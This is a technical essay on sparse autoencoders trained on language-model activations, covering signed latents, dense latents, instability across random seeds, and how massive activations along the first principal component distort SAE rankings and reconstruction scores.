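If pairs exist because activations can't be negative, allowing negative activations should make the pairs unnecessary. *AbsTopK* (Zhu, Khalili and Zhu, 2025) proposes an SAE that keeps the $K$ pre-activations with the largest absolute values, along with their signs, and sets the rest to zero. In one example, a single latent is positive for "man" and negative for "woman" in otherwise identical sentences.

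One signed latent can in principle replace an opposite pair, and it does in artificial data. Wieciech, Awrahman and colleagues (2026) built a signed version of the Gated SAE in *Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders*. On a benchmark of signed signals, it matched an ordinary Gated SAE with twice as many latents.

Their results on real models are harder to interpret. They compared signed SAEs with 16,384 latents to Gated SAEs with 32,768 on activations from Pythia-1B and SmolLM3-3B. At an L0 of 64, the signed SAEs' fraction of variance explained was at most 0.008 lower than the Gated SAEs', and sometimes higher. But many of the Gated SAEs' latents were dead. In the residual stream of Pythia-1B, at an L0 of about 125, 62.6% were dead, leaving about 12,300 live latents. The signed SAE had almost no dead latents, so it had more live latents than the Gated SAE despite being half as wide. Matching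 the larger SAE therefore doesn't show that signed latents replaced pairs.

The evidence on reconstruction also conflicts. Zhu and colleagues found that AbsTopK had lower error than TopK and JumpReLU SAEs at most sparsity levels. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that AbsTopK had 30–40% lower error than TopK on artificial data, but higher error on activations from a language model and a vision model. The paper suggests that differences in training might explain the disagreement.

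The main comparisons by Zhu and colleagues and by Wieciech and colleagues cover reconstruction, steering and dead latents, and do not focus on dense latents. Dorrell writes that opposite pairs disappear with AbsTopK and credits Sun and colleagues with the finding, but Sun and colleagues report antipodality only for TopK and JumpReLU SAEs.

If a signed latent replaces a pair and fires on the same tokens, its frequency is the sum of theirs. Fifty pairs whose latents each fire on 30% of tokens would become 50 latents that each fire on 60%, which would halve the number of dense latents but leave their contribution to L0 at 30. A pair whose latents fire on 6% and 7% of tokens, and so aren't dense by the usual definition, would become one dense latent at 13%. The number of dense latents could therefore fall or rise, and the remaining ones would look even denser.

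Replacing dense pairs with signed latents would also save little space. At layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B, 21 dense latents promote or suppress particular letters. These make up 20% of the layer's dense latents, which implies about 105 dense latents out of roughly 16,000 latents. Even if all 105 were in pairs, signed latents would shrink the dictionary by only about 0.3%. Wieciech and colleagues calculate that their design, which adds three parameters per latent, saves parameters overall only if more than about 0.29% of features come in opposite pairs, for activations with 2,048 dimensions. The dense latents at this layer would only slightly exceed that threshold.

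A signed latent can also create a new problem by combining two unrelated features that happen to point in roughly opposite directions. In the SAEs that Wieciech and colleagues trained, the share of latents used substantially in both directions ranged from 3.9% to 76.7%, and they warn that unrelated features sharing a latent can inflate this figure. In a blinded audit, they rarely found an opposition they could name between a latent's two sides, and the same was true of the ordinary SAEs they tested. When they intervened on the model, though, a single signed latent steered it in both directions, while a pair of supposedly opposite non-negative latents did not.

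## Do dense latents come from the model or from the training procedure?

Sun and colleagues argue that dense latents reflect real properties of the model. Their argument contains three claims, and evidence for one of them doesn't automatically support the others:

- The activations contain a subspace that makes SAEs learn dense latents. Researchers can test this by removing the subspace and retraining, or by checking whether SAEs with different random seeds find the same subspace.
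- Each dense latent matches one signal in the model. Testing this means comparing individual latents with signals that researchers can measure separately, such as a token's position.
- The model uses those signals. Only experiments that change activations inside the running model can test this.

There is good evidence for the subspace but much weaker evidence that individual latents match individual signals, and there is a mathematical reason to expect that some don't.

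### Retraining without the dense subspace

Sun and colleagues trained a TopK SAE on the residual stream at layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B, the model's last layer, using a billion tokens of text. They took the latents that fired on more than 10% of tokens and found the subspace that these latents span. They then set the activations to zero within that subspace. If the columns of $\mathbf{Q}$ are perpendicular unit vectors that span the subspace, the new activations are

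$$\mathbf{x}' = \mathbf{x}-\mathbf{Q}\mathbf{Q}^\top\mathbf{x}.$$

They trained a new SAE from scratch on these. As a control, they removed the subspace spanned by an equal number of non-dense latents and trained a third SAE. They did all of this with dictionaries of 16,384 and 32,768 latents.

At both widths, the SAE trained without the dense subspace learned almost no dense latents, while the control SAE still learned many. The earlier workshop paper, *High Frequency Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, reports the same result in its own version of the experiment.

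This is strong evidence against the idea that SAE training produces dense latents whatever the data. A TopK SAE with the same $K$ has the same number of firings to distribute whether or not the subspace is there. If training tended to produce dense latents regardless of the data, the new SAE would have made other latents dense. Instead, it spread the firings among latents that fire less often.

Sun and colleagues also tracked the number of dense latents during training. In every SAE, the number leveled off within about 100,000 steps. Dense latents are therefore not a sign that training stopped too early, and they don't build up late in training. But this doesn't show that they come from the model, because they would probably also appear early and persist if the training objective rewarded them.

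The experiment covers only one layer, and that layer is unusual. Dense latents are more common in the last two layers of Gemma 2 2B than in the middle layers, and some types are dense only at the last layer. The result may well hold in the middle layers, but it would be worth checking.

### What the control leaves open

The control matches the number of latents, but Sun and colleagues don't report how much variance each removal took out of the activations. Removing the dense subspace almost certainly took out much more. In the earlier hypothetical example, a dense latent accounted for 1,600 times as much squared error as a rare one. *Antipodal Pairing and Mechanistic Signals in Dense SAE Latents* also reports that dense latents align with the principal directions of variance, along which activations vary most. A single direction can hold most of the variance, as it does in the middle layer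 of Gemma 2 2B.

This leaves two explanations. The dense subspace might contain signals that are present on most tokens, or an SAE might learn dense latents for any subspace with enough variance because firing there greatly reduces the reconstruction error. Under both explanations the subspace comes from the model, but only the first implies that the model has dense features.

A stronger control would match the variance. If $\mathbf{P}$ projects onto a subspace and $\boldsymbol{\Sigma}$ is the covariance matrix of the activations, the share of variance that disappears with the subspace is

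$$\frac{\operatorname{tr}(\mathbf{P}\boldsymbol{\Sigma})}{\operatorname{tr}(\boldsymbol{\Sigma})}.$$

Researchers could add non-dense latents to the control until this share equals that of the dense subspace. That might take very many latents, and the control would then remove many more dimensions than the original experiment did.

A simpler option is to remove the top principal components, as many as the dense subspace has dimensions. No other subspace of that size holds more variance, so if dense latents still appeared, variance couldn't be the whole explanation. If they disappeared, the result would be harder to interpret, because the removed subspace could overlap with the dense one. The overlap may be small, though. Sun and colleagues found that one pair of opposite dense latents reconstructs most of the first principal component, but that the others mostly lie outside the top five components.

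One could also shrink the dense subspace instead of removing it, so that its variance per dimension is the same as elsewhere. Its signals would still be there, but firing on them would reduce the reconstruction error much less. If the dense latents disappeared, this would show that their frequency depends on the size of the signals as well as on how often they are present.

Researchers could also train SAEs on data that has the same covariance as real activations but no features, such as random Gaussian vectors. Dense latents in such an SAE would show that covariance is enough to produce them. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, used a related control to study whether latents recur across random seeds. They trained SAEs on a GPT-2 model with random weights, and the share of latents that recurred reliably fell sharply. Counting the dense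 latents in those SAEs would take little extra work.

All of these controls treat the subspace as a unit. Removing one direction at a time would show more about its structure. If each opposite pair of latents reconstructs its own direction, removing that direction should eliminate only that pair. If the arrangement of the remaining latents changed, their directions would depend on each other. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* removes a single direction and retrains, and in some tests compares the result with removing a random direction. But a random direction usually holds very little variance, so that comparison has the same weakness as the control used by Sun and colleagues.

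### Do other seeds find the same subspace?

The random seed sets an SAE's initial weights, so anything that changes with the seed isn't determined by the model alone. *High Frequency Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* reports that the dense subspace stays much the same across seeds, while the individual dense latents change.

Two seeds are unlikely to arrive at similar subspaces by coincidence, so something in the activations probably leads them there. The Gemma Scope SAE at layer 25 has about 105 dense latents, which span at most 105 of the 2,304 dimensions in Gemma 2 2B's residual stream. A random subspace of that size would contain, on average, only 4.6% of a given vector's squared length.

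SAEs trained on different layers provide similar evidence. Sun and colleagues measured the angles between the subspaces spanned by latents above 20% density at each pair of layers in Gemma 2 2B. The subspaces from layers 0–4 were similar to one another, as were those from layers 10–22. Each layer adds to the residual stream without replacing it, so a subspace that belongs to the model could easily persist from layer to layer. For comparison, they took 100 random non-dense latents from each layer, and these spanned almost perpendicular subspaces. This comparison is weak, though, because two random samples of 100 latents from the same dictionary would share few latents and so would also span very different subspaces.

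Individual latents often do not recur when an SAE is trained again with a different random seed. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2026) found that only 30% of latents were shared across seeds in SAEs with 131,000 latents trained on a feedforward network in Llama 3 8B.

Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 TopK SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents and $K=64$, changing only the initial weights. They counted a latent as recurring in another SAE if that SAE had a decoder vector with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to the latent's own. About half of the latents recurred in at least 95% of the other SAEs, and about a tenth recurred in 5% or fewer.

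The decoder vectors of the unstable latents filled a smaller region than those of the stable latents. Their effective rank (roughly, the number of dimensions that a set of vectors fills) was 59–65% of the model's 768 dimensions, compared with about 80% for the stable latents. The main directions of that region in one SAE also fit the unstable latents of the other SAEs well. Gerasimov and colleagues conclude that SAEs trained with different seeds often learn different directions within the same subspace.

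The same thing seems to happen with dense latents, but these results aren't direct evidence for it. The unstable latents in GPT-2 fired on 0.18% of tokens on average and the stable ones on 0.44%, so both groups were mostly far from dense. Their shared region was also much larger than a typical dense subspace, at about 450 to 500 of 768 dimensions, and two regions that large in the same space have to overlap a good deal.

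When Gerasimov and colleagues increased the number of training tokens from 10 million to 10 billion, the share of unstable latents fell at first but levelled off at about 8%.

A latent that recurs across seeds isn't necessarily easy to interpret. EleutherAI scored written explanations for more than 7,000 latents from two SAEs trained with different seeds. Latents whose explanations scored low fired more often, whether or not they had a close match in the other SAE.

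### Why many bases work equally well

A two-dimensional example shows why a subspace can recur when its latents don't. Suppose a model uses two perpendicular directions to represent a token's distance from the start of its sentence and its distance from the start of its paragraph, each measured relative to its average. Both signals vary on every token, so an SAE can represent each with a pair of latents pointing in opposite directions.

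Another SAE could use two different perpendicular directions in the same plane, $\mathbf{u}=(0.6,\,0.8)$ and $\mathbf{v}=(-0.8,\,0.6)$, with an opposite pair along each. Here are the values on four tokens:

| Signal A | Signal B | Value along u | Value along v | Latents active in either SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 2.6 | −1.8 | 2 |
| −1 | 2 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 2 | −3 | −1.2 | −3.4 | 2 |
| −4 | −1 | −3.2 | 2.6 | 2 |

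A negative value means that the other latent in the pair fires. Both SAEs reconstruct every token exactly with two active latents, so they have the same reconstruction error and L0. The same is true of almost any other rotation. TopK training therefore doesn't favor the directions that the model uses, and the initial weights can determine which directions the SAE learns.

Sparsity usually prevents this. If A and B are each present on a share $p$ of tokens, independently, the SAE that matches the signals uses $2p$ latents per token on average. In the rotated SAE, both pairs have to fire whenever either signal is present, which happens on a share $1-(1-p)^2 = 2p-p^2$ of tokens. It therefore uses $2(2p-p^2)$ latents per token on average, which is $2p(1-p)$ more.

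| Share of tokens with each signal | L0, matching SAE | L0, rotated SAE | Extra latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.10 | 0.195 | 0.095 |
| 50% | 1.00 | 1.50 | 0.50 |
| 90% | 1.80 | 1.98 | 0.18 |
| 100% | 2.00 | 2.00 | 0 |

The rotated SAE wastes the most when the signals are present half of the time and nothing when they are always present. The ambiguity is therefore greatest for signals that need a latent on nearly every token, and a latent can be dense without being ambiguous in this way.

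For an opposite pair, the relevant frequency is the combined frequency of both latents. If each fires on nearly half of all tokens, sparsity barely affects the choice of direction. The direction of a single latent that fires on 15% of tokens, like some of the letter latents at layer 25, should be much better determined. If so, letter latents should recur across seeds more reliably than the densest pairs, which researchers could check with existing methods.

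An L1 penalty can also settle the choice between the two SAEs, because the penalty depends on the size of the activations. In the four-token example, the activations add up to 17 in the SAE that matches the signals and 17.8 in the rotated one, so an L1 penalty would slightly favour the first. Gerasimov and colleagues found that at most 0.6% of latents were unstable in SAEs with a plain ReLU and an L1 penalty, compared with 5.3% to 11.8% in TopK SAEs, where the share rose with $K$. However, the L1 SAEs explained less of the variance. The next section covers a similar effect of the L1 penalty on massive activations.

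An SAE can learn the same directions with every seed even if they aren't the directions the model uses. Suppose the signals A and B each take only the values 2 and −2. Every token then lies on one of the two diagonals of the plane, and a single latent along that diagonal can reconstruct it with an activation of about 2.8. An SAE whose latents match the signals needs two latents per token, each with an activation of 2, for a total of 4. Both an L0 and an L1 penalty would therefore favour the diagonals, and the SAE could learn them with every seed.

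Sun and colleagues acknowledge the problem. They write that dense latents may span the model's dense signals without lining up with them, because a linear combination of the true directions would reconstruct the activations just as well. They suspect that this happens with sentence and paragraph position. Some of their latents correlate with the distance from both the last full stop and the last line break, and it is hard to tell which one they track. (The two distances are also correlated in ordinary text, which would blur the distinction even for a perfectly aligned latent.)

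The reader who called the frequency penalty ad hoc, in a comment on Google DeepMind's 2025 note *Removing High Frequency Latents from JumpReLU SAEs*, raised a similar possibility. The reader argued that dense latents could look uninterpretable at a glance if they are basis directions for a dense subspace. In that case, a penalty that splits them into rarer latents could move the SAE further from the model's features. A reply on behalf of the note's authors called this "pretty plausible".

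### A dense subspace without dense signals

Sun and colleagues also suspect that some dense latents are noisy mixtures of sparse features, and they say that distinguishing these from true dense features is still an open problem. The retraining experiment can't tell them apart, because if many sparse features share a small subspace, removing that subspace removes them all.

Gerasimov and colleagues give an artificial example of how this could work. They created 100 features in a 32-dimensional space, with 80 pointing in unrelated directions and 20 lying in a single plane. They generated each activation by adding up eight features, then trained TopK SAEs with different seeds. If every feature is equally likely to be chosen, each one is present in 8% of activations, which isn't dense by the usual definition. But at least one of the 20 features in the plane is present in about 84% of activations,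 so the plane as a whole is dense.

The SAEs recovered the 80 unrelated features almost perfectly. Latents for the features in the plane recurred in only about a quarter of the other runs, and few matched a true feature well, although the subspace they spanned was similar across seeds. With 20 features in two dimensions, many pairs point in nearly the same direction, so an SAE can replace one with another with little increase in loss.

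Gerasimov and colleagues built the example to explain instability, not density, and they note that it doesn't prove real latents are unstable for this reason. But it shows that a frequently used subspace that recurs across seeds, like the one in the retraining experiment, need not contain any dense signal. Determining whether it does requires evidence about particular latents, and Sun and colleagues have explained fewer than half of the dense latents so far.

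### Does the model use the subspace?

The retraining experiment doesn't test whether the model uses the subspace. Sun and colleagues removed the subspace from the SAE's training activations, so the result concerns only what that SAE learned. A model could carry a large signal that none of its later computations depend on, and an SAE would still have to reconstruct it.

A separate experiment changed activations while the model ran, to test whether the model uses the subspace spanned by the dense latents. At layer 25, fixing the activations along the directions of some dense latents changed the uncertainty of the model's next-token predictions far more than doing the same for 50 randomly chosen latents. For other dense latents, the effect was negligible. The model therefore uses at least part of the subspace.

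The choice of basis also complicates such experiments. In the two-signal example, take the token where A is 3 and B is 1. A researcher using an SAE with the rotated directions might remove the component along $\mathbf{u}$ to test what that pair of latents does. This would leave the activation at (1.44, −1.08), which roughly halves A and reverses the sign of B. The researcher could easily attribute any resulting change in the model's output to one signal when it came from both.

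Removing the whole plane has the same effect whichever basis the SAE learned, so it is a more reliable test of whether the model uses a dense subspace. However, it can't show which signals within the subspace matter.

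## What happens when one direction holds most of the variance?

In the earlier examples, an SAE could learn any of many sets of directions because two signals were present on nearly every token. A single signal can have a similar effect if it is large enough. In the middle layers of many language models, most of the variance lies along one direction, the first principal component (PC1). TopK SAEs reconstruct that direction differently with each random seed, and the usual reconstruction score overstates how well they reconstruct everything else. Nathan Delisle and Chenhao Tan of the University of Chicago examine both problems in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*.

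### Massive activations and the first token

Massive activations are extreme values in a few dimensions of the activation vector. They appear at only a few token positions, often the first. Early feed-forward layers write them into the residual stream, where they help create attention sinks, which are tokens that receive a lot of attention in later layers regardless of their content.

A few such tokens can dominate the variance because variance depends on squared distances. Suppose a share $q$ of tokens lies $A$ units away from the rest along one direction, and the ordinary variation in all directions adds up to $V$. That direction's share of the variance is then about

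$$\frac{q(1-q)A^2}{q(1-q)A^2+V}.$$

With $q=1.4\%$, $A=50$ and $V=1$, the share is 97%, although 98.6% of the tokens are ordinary.

Delisle and Tan measured PC1's share of the variance at the middle layer of ten models. It ranged from 70% in Gemma 2 9B to 99.9% in Qwen-2.5-7B. In Pythia-160M, where they measured every layer, it was 5% for the token embeddings, 59% after layer 2 and 93% after layer 3, and it stayed above 87% until layer 9. In copies of the model with random weights, PC1's share never went much above 5%, so the high share comes from training the language model.

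PC1 mostly reflects the length, or norm, of the activation vector. In Pythia-1.4B, the correlation between the two is above 0.999 in absolute value, so a latent that points along PC1 effectively measures the norm. Qwen-2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B both depend on this direction. When Delisle and Tan replaced the PC1 component with its average, the next-token loss rose from 2.58 to 8.44 in Qwen and from 2.60 to 4.61 in Llama. Replacing it with the average for the same token position raised Qwen's loss to 4.44 but left Llama's at 2.60, so in Llama the component does little more than indicate token position.

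The first token accounts for nearly all of the effect in some models and little of it in others. These are PC1's shares of the variance on passages of up to 128 tokens, with PC1 recomputed for each set of tokens:

| Model | All tokens | Without the first token | Also without special tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 96.7% | 3.9% | 3.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.6% | 2.9% | 2.9% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 95.7% | 91.6% | 91.6% |
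| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 99.7% | 99.7% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 76.5% | 66.7% | 14.9% |

The Llama result depends on whether each text begins with its usual start marker. When the marker was absent, PC1 still held 91% of the variance after Delisle and Tan dropped the first token, so other tokens must also have had very large activations.

Rescaling an SAE's inputs can avoid the problem. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* describes normalizing every GPT-2 activation to length one before encoding, so that the first token in a sequence counts no more than any other.

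### One signal, many reconstructions

Suppose a token's activation is 120 units along the unit vector $\mathbf{v}$ (the PC1 direction) and nothing else. The simplest reconstruction is a single latent with decoder vector $\mathbf{v}$ and activation 120. But two latents that each point only partly along $\mathbf{v}$ can also do it. Let $\mathbf{u}$ be any unit vector perpendicular to $\mathbf{v}$, and let the decoder vectors be

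$$\mathbf{d}_1 = 0.6\,\mathbf{v}+0.8\,\mathbf{u},\qquad \mathbf{d}_2 = 0.6\,\mathbf{v}-0.8\,\mathbf{u}.$$

If both fire with strength 100, they add $60\mathbf{v}+80\mathbf{u}$ and $60\mathbf{v}-80\mathbf{u}$. The $\mathbf{u}$ components cancel, which leaves exactly $120\mathbf{v}$.

| | One aligned latent | Two partly aligned latents |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction error | 0 | 0 |
| Active latents | 1 | 2 |
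| Sum of activations | 120 | 200 |

TopK training doesn't penalize the sum of activations, so using the second latent doesn't increase the loss if one of the token's k slots is free. Delisle and Tan call partly aligned latents like these "tiles". They prove that infinitely many TopK SAEs perfectly reconstruct an isolated signal of this kind, and that two of these SAEs can have decoder vectors that barely resemble each other.

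The example also shows why tiles rarely match across seeds. An SAE trained with another seed could use a different direction $\mathbf{u}'$, perpendicular to both $\mathbf{v}$ and $\mathbf{u}$. The cosine similarity between $0.6\mathbf{v}+0.8\mathbf{u}$ and $0.6\mathbf{v}+0.8\mathbf{u}'$ is only $0.6^2$, or 0.36, although both latents help to reconstruct the same signal. Two latents that point almost exactly along $\mathbf{v}$ would match regardless of their small remaining components.

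Removing a single tile can add a direction to the reconstruction that was not in the activation. Without $\mathbf{d}_2$, the reconstruction is $60\mathbf{v}+80\mathbf{u}$, which has lost half of the signal along $\mathbf{v}$ and gained 80 units along $\mathbf{u}$. Removing both tiles leaves an error only along $\mathbf{v}$.

### Tiles in trained SAEs

Delisle and Tan trained TopK SAEs on the same middle layers, with $K=64$ and four times as many latents as activation dimensions. They used five million tokens of Wikipedia text and, for most models, five seeds. They tested recurrence as Gerasimov and colleagues did, with a cosine similarity threshold of 0.7. A latent's PC1 alignment is the squared cosine between its decoder vector and PC1, so each latent in the example has an alignment of 0.36.

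Each model had between 38 and 106 tiles, about 1% of the latents that were still active after training. Between 0% and 2.6% of the tiles recurred. The rate for whole dictionaries was between 44% and 68%, including the SAEs described below that Delisle and Tan trained without PC1. Latents with an alignment of at least 0.6 recurred in every run. Gemma 2 2B's SAE had two of these latents, four other SAEs had one each, and the remaining five had none.

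The number of tiles seems to depend more on $K$ than on dictionary size. In GPT-2, the median was 35 tiles at $K=32$, 65 at $K=64$ and about 70 at $K=128$, but it stayed at about 65 when the dictionary was halved or doubled. This makes sense if tiles mostly fill the $K$ slots for active latents on tokens with massive activations. On GPT-2's large-norm tokens, about 63 of the 64 active latents had a PC1 alignment of at least 0.01.

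Those places could have been useful, though. Training without PC1 reduced the error outside PC1 on the same tokens by more than half, so an SAE with one aligned latent and 63 others should have a lower loss on those tokens. The indifference in the two-latent example therefore can't be the whole explanation. Training may get stuck with the tiles it happens to start with.

Delisle and Tan found that initializing one decoder vector along PC1 helped only partly. The median number of tiles in GPT-2 fell from 65 to one, but the fraction of variance unexplained outside PC1 rose from 0.149 to 0.165, and about a quarter of the active latents died.

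Tiles matter for interpretability because researchers often identify important latents by removing them one at a time. Delisle and Tan set each latent to zero in the reconstruction and ranked the latents by how much the model's next-token loss rose. In five models (GPT-2, Qwen-2.5-7B and three Pythia models), an average of 43.5 to 48 of the top 50 latents had no match in an SAE trained with another seed, compared with 19 to 27 of 50 random latents. The problem was milder in Llama-3.1-8B, where 39.5% of the top 50 had a match. In Gemma 2 2B and 9B, the two models where PC1 held the least variance, 87% and 92% of the top 50 had a match, a higher rate than for the dictionary as a whole.

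Most of a top latent's apparent importance came from the cancellation that removing it broke. Removing only the part of its contribution perpendicular to PC1 raised the loss by 88% to 100% as much as removing the whole contribution, in the four models for which the researchers highlight this result. The SAE still reconstructed PC1 correctly in this test, so losing PC1 can't have caused the increase.

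Setting a latent to zero is also an unnatural test for tiles, which normally fire together. Delisle and Tan instead replaced each positive activation with a positive activation of the same latent from another token. In GPT-2, 83% of the top 50 then recurred, even in the ordinary SAE. But only 27.5% did in Pythia-1.4B, so this replacement doesn't always fix the ranking.

### The effect of an L1 term

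An L1 penalty should discourage tiles because they need a larger total activation. By the triangle inequality, the activations in any exact reconstruction with unit decoder vectors sum to at least the length of the reconstructed vector. The sum equals that length only if every active latent's decoder vector points in the same direction as the reconstructed vector. In the example, the minimum is 120 and the tiles need 200.

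Delisle and Tan added a penalty of $\beta$ times the sum of activations to the TopK loss on GPT-2. With $\beta=0.3$, the share of the top 50 latents that recurred rose from 6.4% to 94.9%. L0 fell only from 64.00 to 63.47, and reconstruction outside PC1 stayed about the same.

The penalty raised the number of partly aligned latents (those with an alignment between 0.01 and 0.3) from 65 to 1,307 per SAE, although the example might suggest that it would remove them. The share of these latents that recurred rose from 3% to 72%. For the top 50, the average similarity between matched decoder vectors after removing PC1 also rose, from 0.165 to 0.831. The L1 term seems to make SAEs with different seeds learn more similar perpendicular components. The two-latent theory explains why aligned latents incur a smaller penalty, but it doesn't predict the large increase in partly aligned ones.

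The coefficient also needs tuning. In separate GPT-2 runs with clipped gradients, the same $\beta$ produced an SAE that had an L0 of 0.05 and reconstructed nothing outside PC1.

Ordinary ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty had a top-50 recurrence of 95% to 100% in all eight models that Delisle and Tan tested. In the models where PC1 held at least 93% of the variance, top-50 recurrence for TopK, BatchTopK and a version of JumpReLU with scheduled thresholds was 7 to 53 percentage points lower than recurrence across their whole dictionaries. For Gated SAEs, top-50 recurrence ranged from 11% in GPT-2 to 99% in Llama-3.1-8B. The L1 penalty in Gated SAEs doesn't directly affect the parameters that only set how strongly a latent fires. Adding a penalty on the final activations raised the GPT-2 figure to 98%.

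### Why variance explained can look too high

PC1 also affects the usual measure of reconstruction. Let $w_1$ be PC1's share of the variance, and split the reconstruction error into a part along PC1 and a part perpendicular to it. Their squared lengths add up to the total squared error. Writing $U$ for the fraction of variance unexplained overall, $U_1$ for the same fraction along PC1 and $U_\perp$ for the fraction in all other directions, we get

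$$U = w_1U_1+(1-w_1)U_\perp.$$

SAEs reconstruct PC1 almost perfectly, because its variance is so large that even a small relative error there would add a lot to the loss. With $U_1\approx 0$,

$$U_\perp\approx\frac{U}{1-w_1}.$$

For the Qwen-2.5-7B SAEs, $U$ was 0.000370, so they explained 99.96% of the variance. But PC1 alone held 99.888%, leaving 0.112% for everything else. Dividing 0.000370 by 0.00112 gives 0.33, so the SAEs left a third of the variance outside PC1 unexplained.

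| Model | Share of variance on PC1 | Total variance explained | Unexplained outside PC1 | Understated by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 99.96% | 33.0% | 892 |
| GPT-2 | 96.9% | 99.56% | 14.1% | 32 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.7% | 99.17% | 25.5% | 31 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 77.6% | 95.3% | 20.8% | 4.5 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 69.3% | 93.3% | 21.7% | 3.3 |

The Qwen SAEs had the highest variance explained of the nine models in this test but the worst reconstruction outside the first principal component (PC1). Keeping only PC1 would explain 99.89% of Qwen's variance.

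Two SAEs trained on the same activations have the same $w_1$, so the total score usually still ranks them correctly. Comparisons between models or layers are much less reliable, and so are claims that an SAE captures nearly everything in a layer.

The SAEs did learn a good deal outside PC1. On GPT-2, the SAE left 14% of the variance outside PC1 unexplained, compared with 36% for a baseline that picked the 64 largest remaining principal components for each token.

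### Removing PC1 before training

Delisle and Tan's solution, which they call PC1 bypass, is to take PC1 out of the SAE's input and add it back to the output. If $\boldsymbol{\mu}$ is the average activation and $\mathbf{v}_1$ is the PC1 direction, the SAE sees only

$$\mathbf{x}_\perp=(\mathbf{x}-\boldsymbol{\mu})-\big(\mathbf{v}_1\cdot(\mathbf{x}-\boldsymbol{\mu})\big)\mathbf{v}_1.$$

The subtracted term and the average are added back to the reconstruction, so the language model still receives the exact PC1 component, which it needs for attention sinks.

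In the affected models, bypass raised the recurrence of the top 50 latents from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%. Reconstruction improved much less evenly. The error outside PC1 fell by 33.9% in Qwen-2.5-7B but by 0.8–4.9% in the other models. The extra next-token loss from replacing activations with their reconstructions fell by 44% in Qwen and by 0.6–10.6% in the others.

Bypass has a slight advantage in these comparisons because it uses 64 latents plus the PC1 coefficient. When Delisle and Tan tested it with 63 latents plus the coefficient, it kept 99.4% of the improvement in Qwen and 68% to 80% in the three other models they checked.

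Excluding latents with a PC1 alignment of at least 0.01 from the ranking, without changing the SAE, works nearly as well for choosing latents. This dropped between 0.7% and 3.9% of the active latents, and 77.5% to 96% of the new top 50 recurred. The new top 50 were less important individually. In GPT-2, removing one of them raised the loss by 0.013 on average, compared with 0.097 for the original top 50.

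On three models, the new rankings also found latents that were better for changing the model's behavior. In one test, the researchers changed the activations of five of the top 50 latents to make a model switch between "is" and "are". When they excluded PC1-aligned latents from the ranking, the success rate rose from zero to 9.0% on GPT-2, 31.9% on Pythia-1.4B and 4.2% on Qwen-2.5-7B. With bypass, it rose to 7.1%, 37.5% and 2.0%. On Gemma 2 2B, the rate was 64% to 65% with every ranking.

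Delisle and Tan also had one language model write an explanation of each latent and a second use the explanation to predict where the latent fires. For the 100 most important latents, bypass raised the prediction score in Pythia-1.4B from 0.551 to 0.732, where 0.5 is chance, but lowered it in Llama-3.1-8B from 0.835 to 0.742. Many of Llama's tiles fire almost only on the first token, which may make them easy to explain even though they don't recur. For 100 random latents, bypass changed the scores by about 0.03 or less in every model. Classifiers that used 20 latents to sort text by topic or sentiment stayed within one percentage point of their previous accuracy on average with bypass.

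The bypass doesn't make the whole dictionary more stable. In GPT-2, the recurrence rate for all latents was 46.6% without the bypass and 44.3% with it. The bypass also sets aside a dense signal without making it sparse. The PC1 coefficient is nonzero on practically every token, and the L0 of the bypass SAE doesn't count it.

### SAEs that are less affected

Bypass helps Gemma 2 models only slightly, raising the recurrence of the top 50 from 87% to 93.5% in the 2B model and from 92% to 94.5% in the 9B model. It also doesn't help where PC1 is small. At the last layer of Pythia-1.4B, where PC1 holds 11% of the variance, bypass lowered the recurrence rate from 96% to 92%.

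Delisle and Tan also checked 44 publicly released SAEs from four collections by dividing the fraction of variance unexplained outside PC1 by the fraction unexplained overall. A ratio of 1 would mean no distortion. The median ratio was between 1.02 and 1.05 for Gemma Scope, Llama Scope and OpenAI's GPT-2 SAEs, but 2.1 for Gemma Scope 2. A few Gemma Scope SAEs had higher ratios, including about 1.56 at layer 21 of Gemma 2 9B.

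Much of the difference comes from how researchers prepare the activations. One of OpenAI's GPT-2 SAEs has a ratio of 1.03 on the rescaled activations it was built for and 10.9 on the original ones. Qwen Scope's training excluded activations with extreme norms. On unfiltered text, the median ratio for these SAEs was 98.8, but dropping about 0.8% of the activations brought it down to about 1.03 at the early and middle layers. Longer text also lowers the ratio, because first tokens make up a smaller share of the total. For a released Pythia-160M SAE, the ratio was 8.1 on 128-token passages and 1.5 on contexts of 2,049 tokens.

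Filtering out large-norm tokens during training is a problem if the SAE later has to run on every token. On GPT-2, SAEs trained this way reconstructed ordinary tokens about as well as bypass SAEs but failed on the large-norm tokens. Putting their reconstructions into the model raised its next-token loss to 5.32, compared with 4.11 for the standard SAEs.

### PC1 alignment is not density

A latent can align with PC1 without being dense, since alignment depends on the latent's direction and density is how often it fires. A few tokens can cause PC1 to hold almost all of the variance, so a latent that reconstructs it may fire very rarely. In Llama-3.1-8B, 62 tiles fire almost exclusively on the first token, so they are far from dense on full 128-token passages.

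Delisle and Tan don't list each tile's firing frequency, but the average can be calculated from their other figures. For three models, they report how many latents with a PC1 alignment of at least 0.01 fire on large-norm tokens (1.4% to 2.9% of all tokens) and on ordinary ones. Dividing the average number active per token by the total number of such latents gives their mean firing frequency.

| Model | PC1-aligned latents | Active on a large-norm token | Active on an ordinary token | Mean firing frequency |
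|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 67 | 63.1 | 2.9 | 5.5% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 68 | 62.9 | 1.3 | 4.4% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 106 | 63.2 | 26.9 | 26% |

In GPT-2, these latents' firing frequencies add up to about 3.7, so at most 36 of the 67 can fire on more than 10% of tokens. The true number is probably much smaller, since nearly all 67 fire on the large-norm tokens and only about three fire on an ordinary token.

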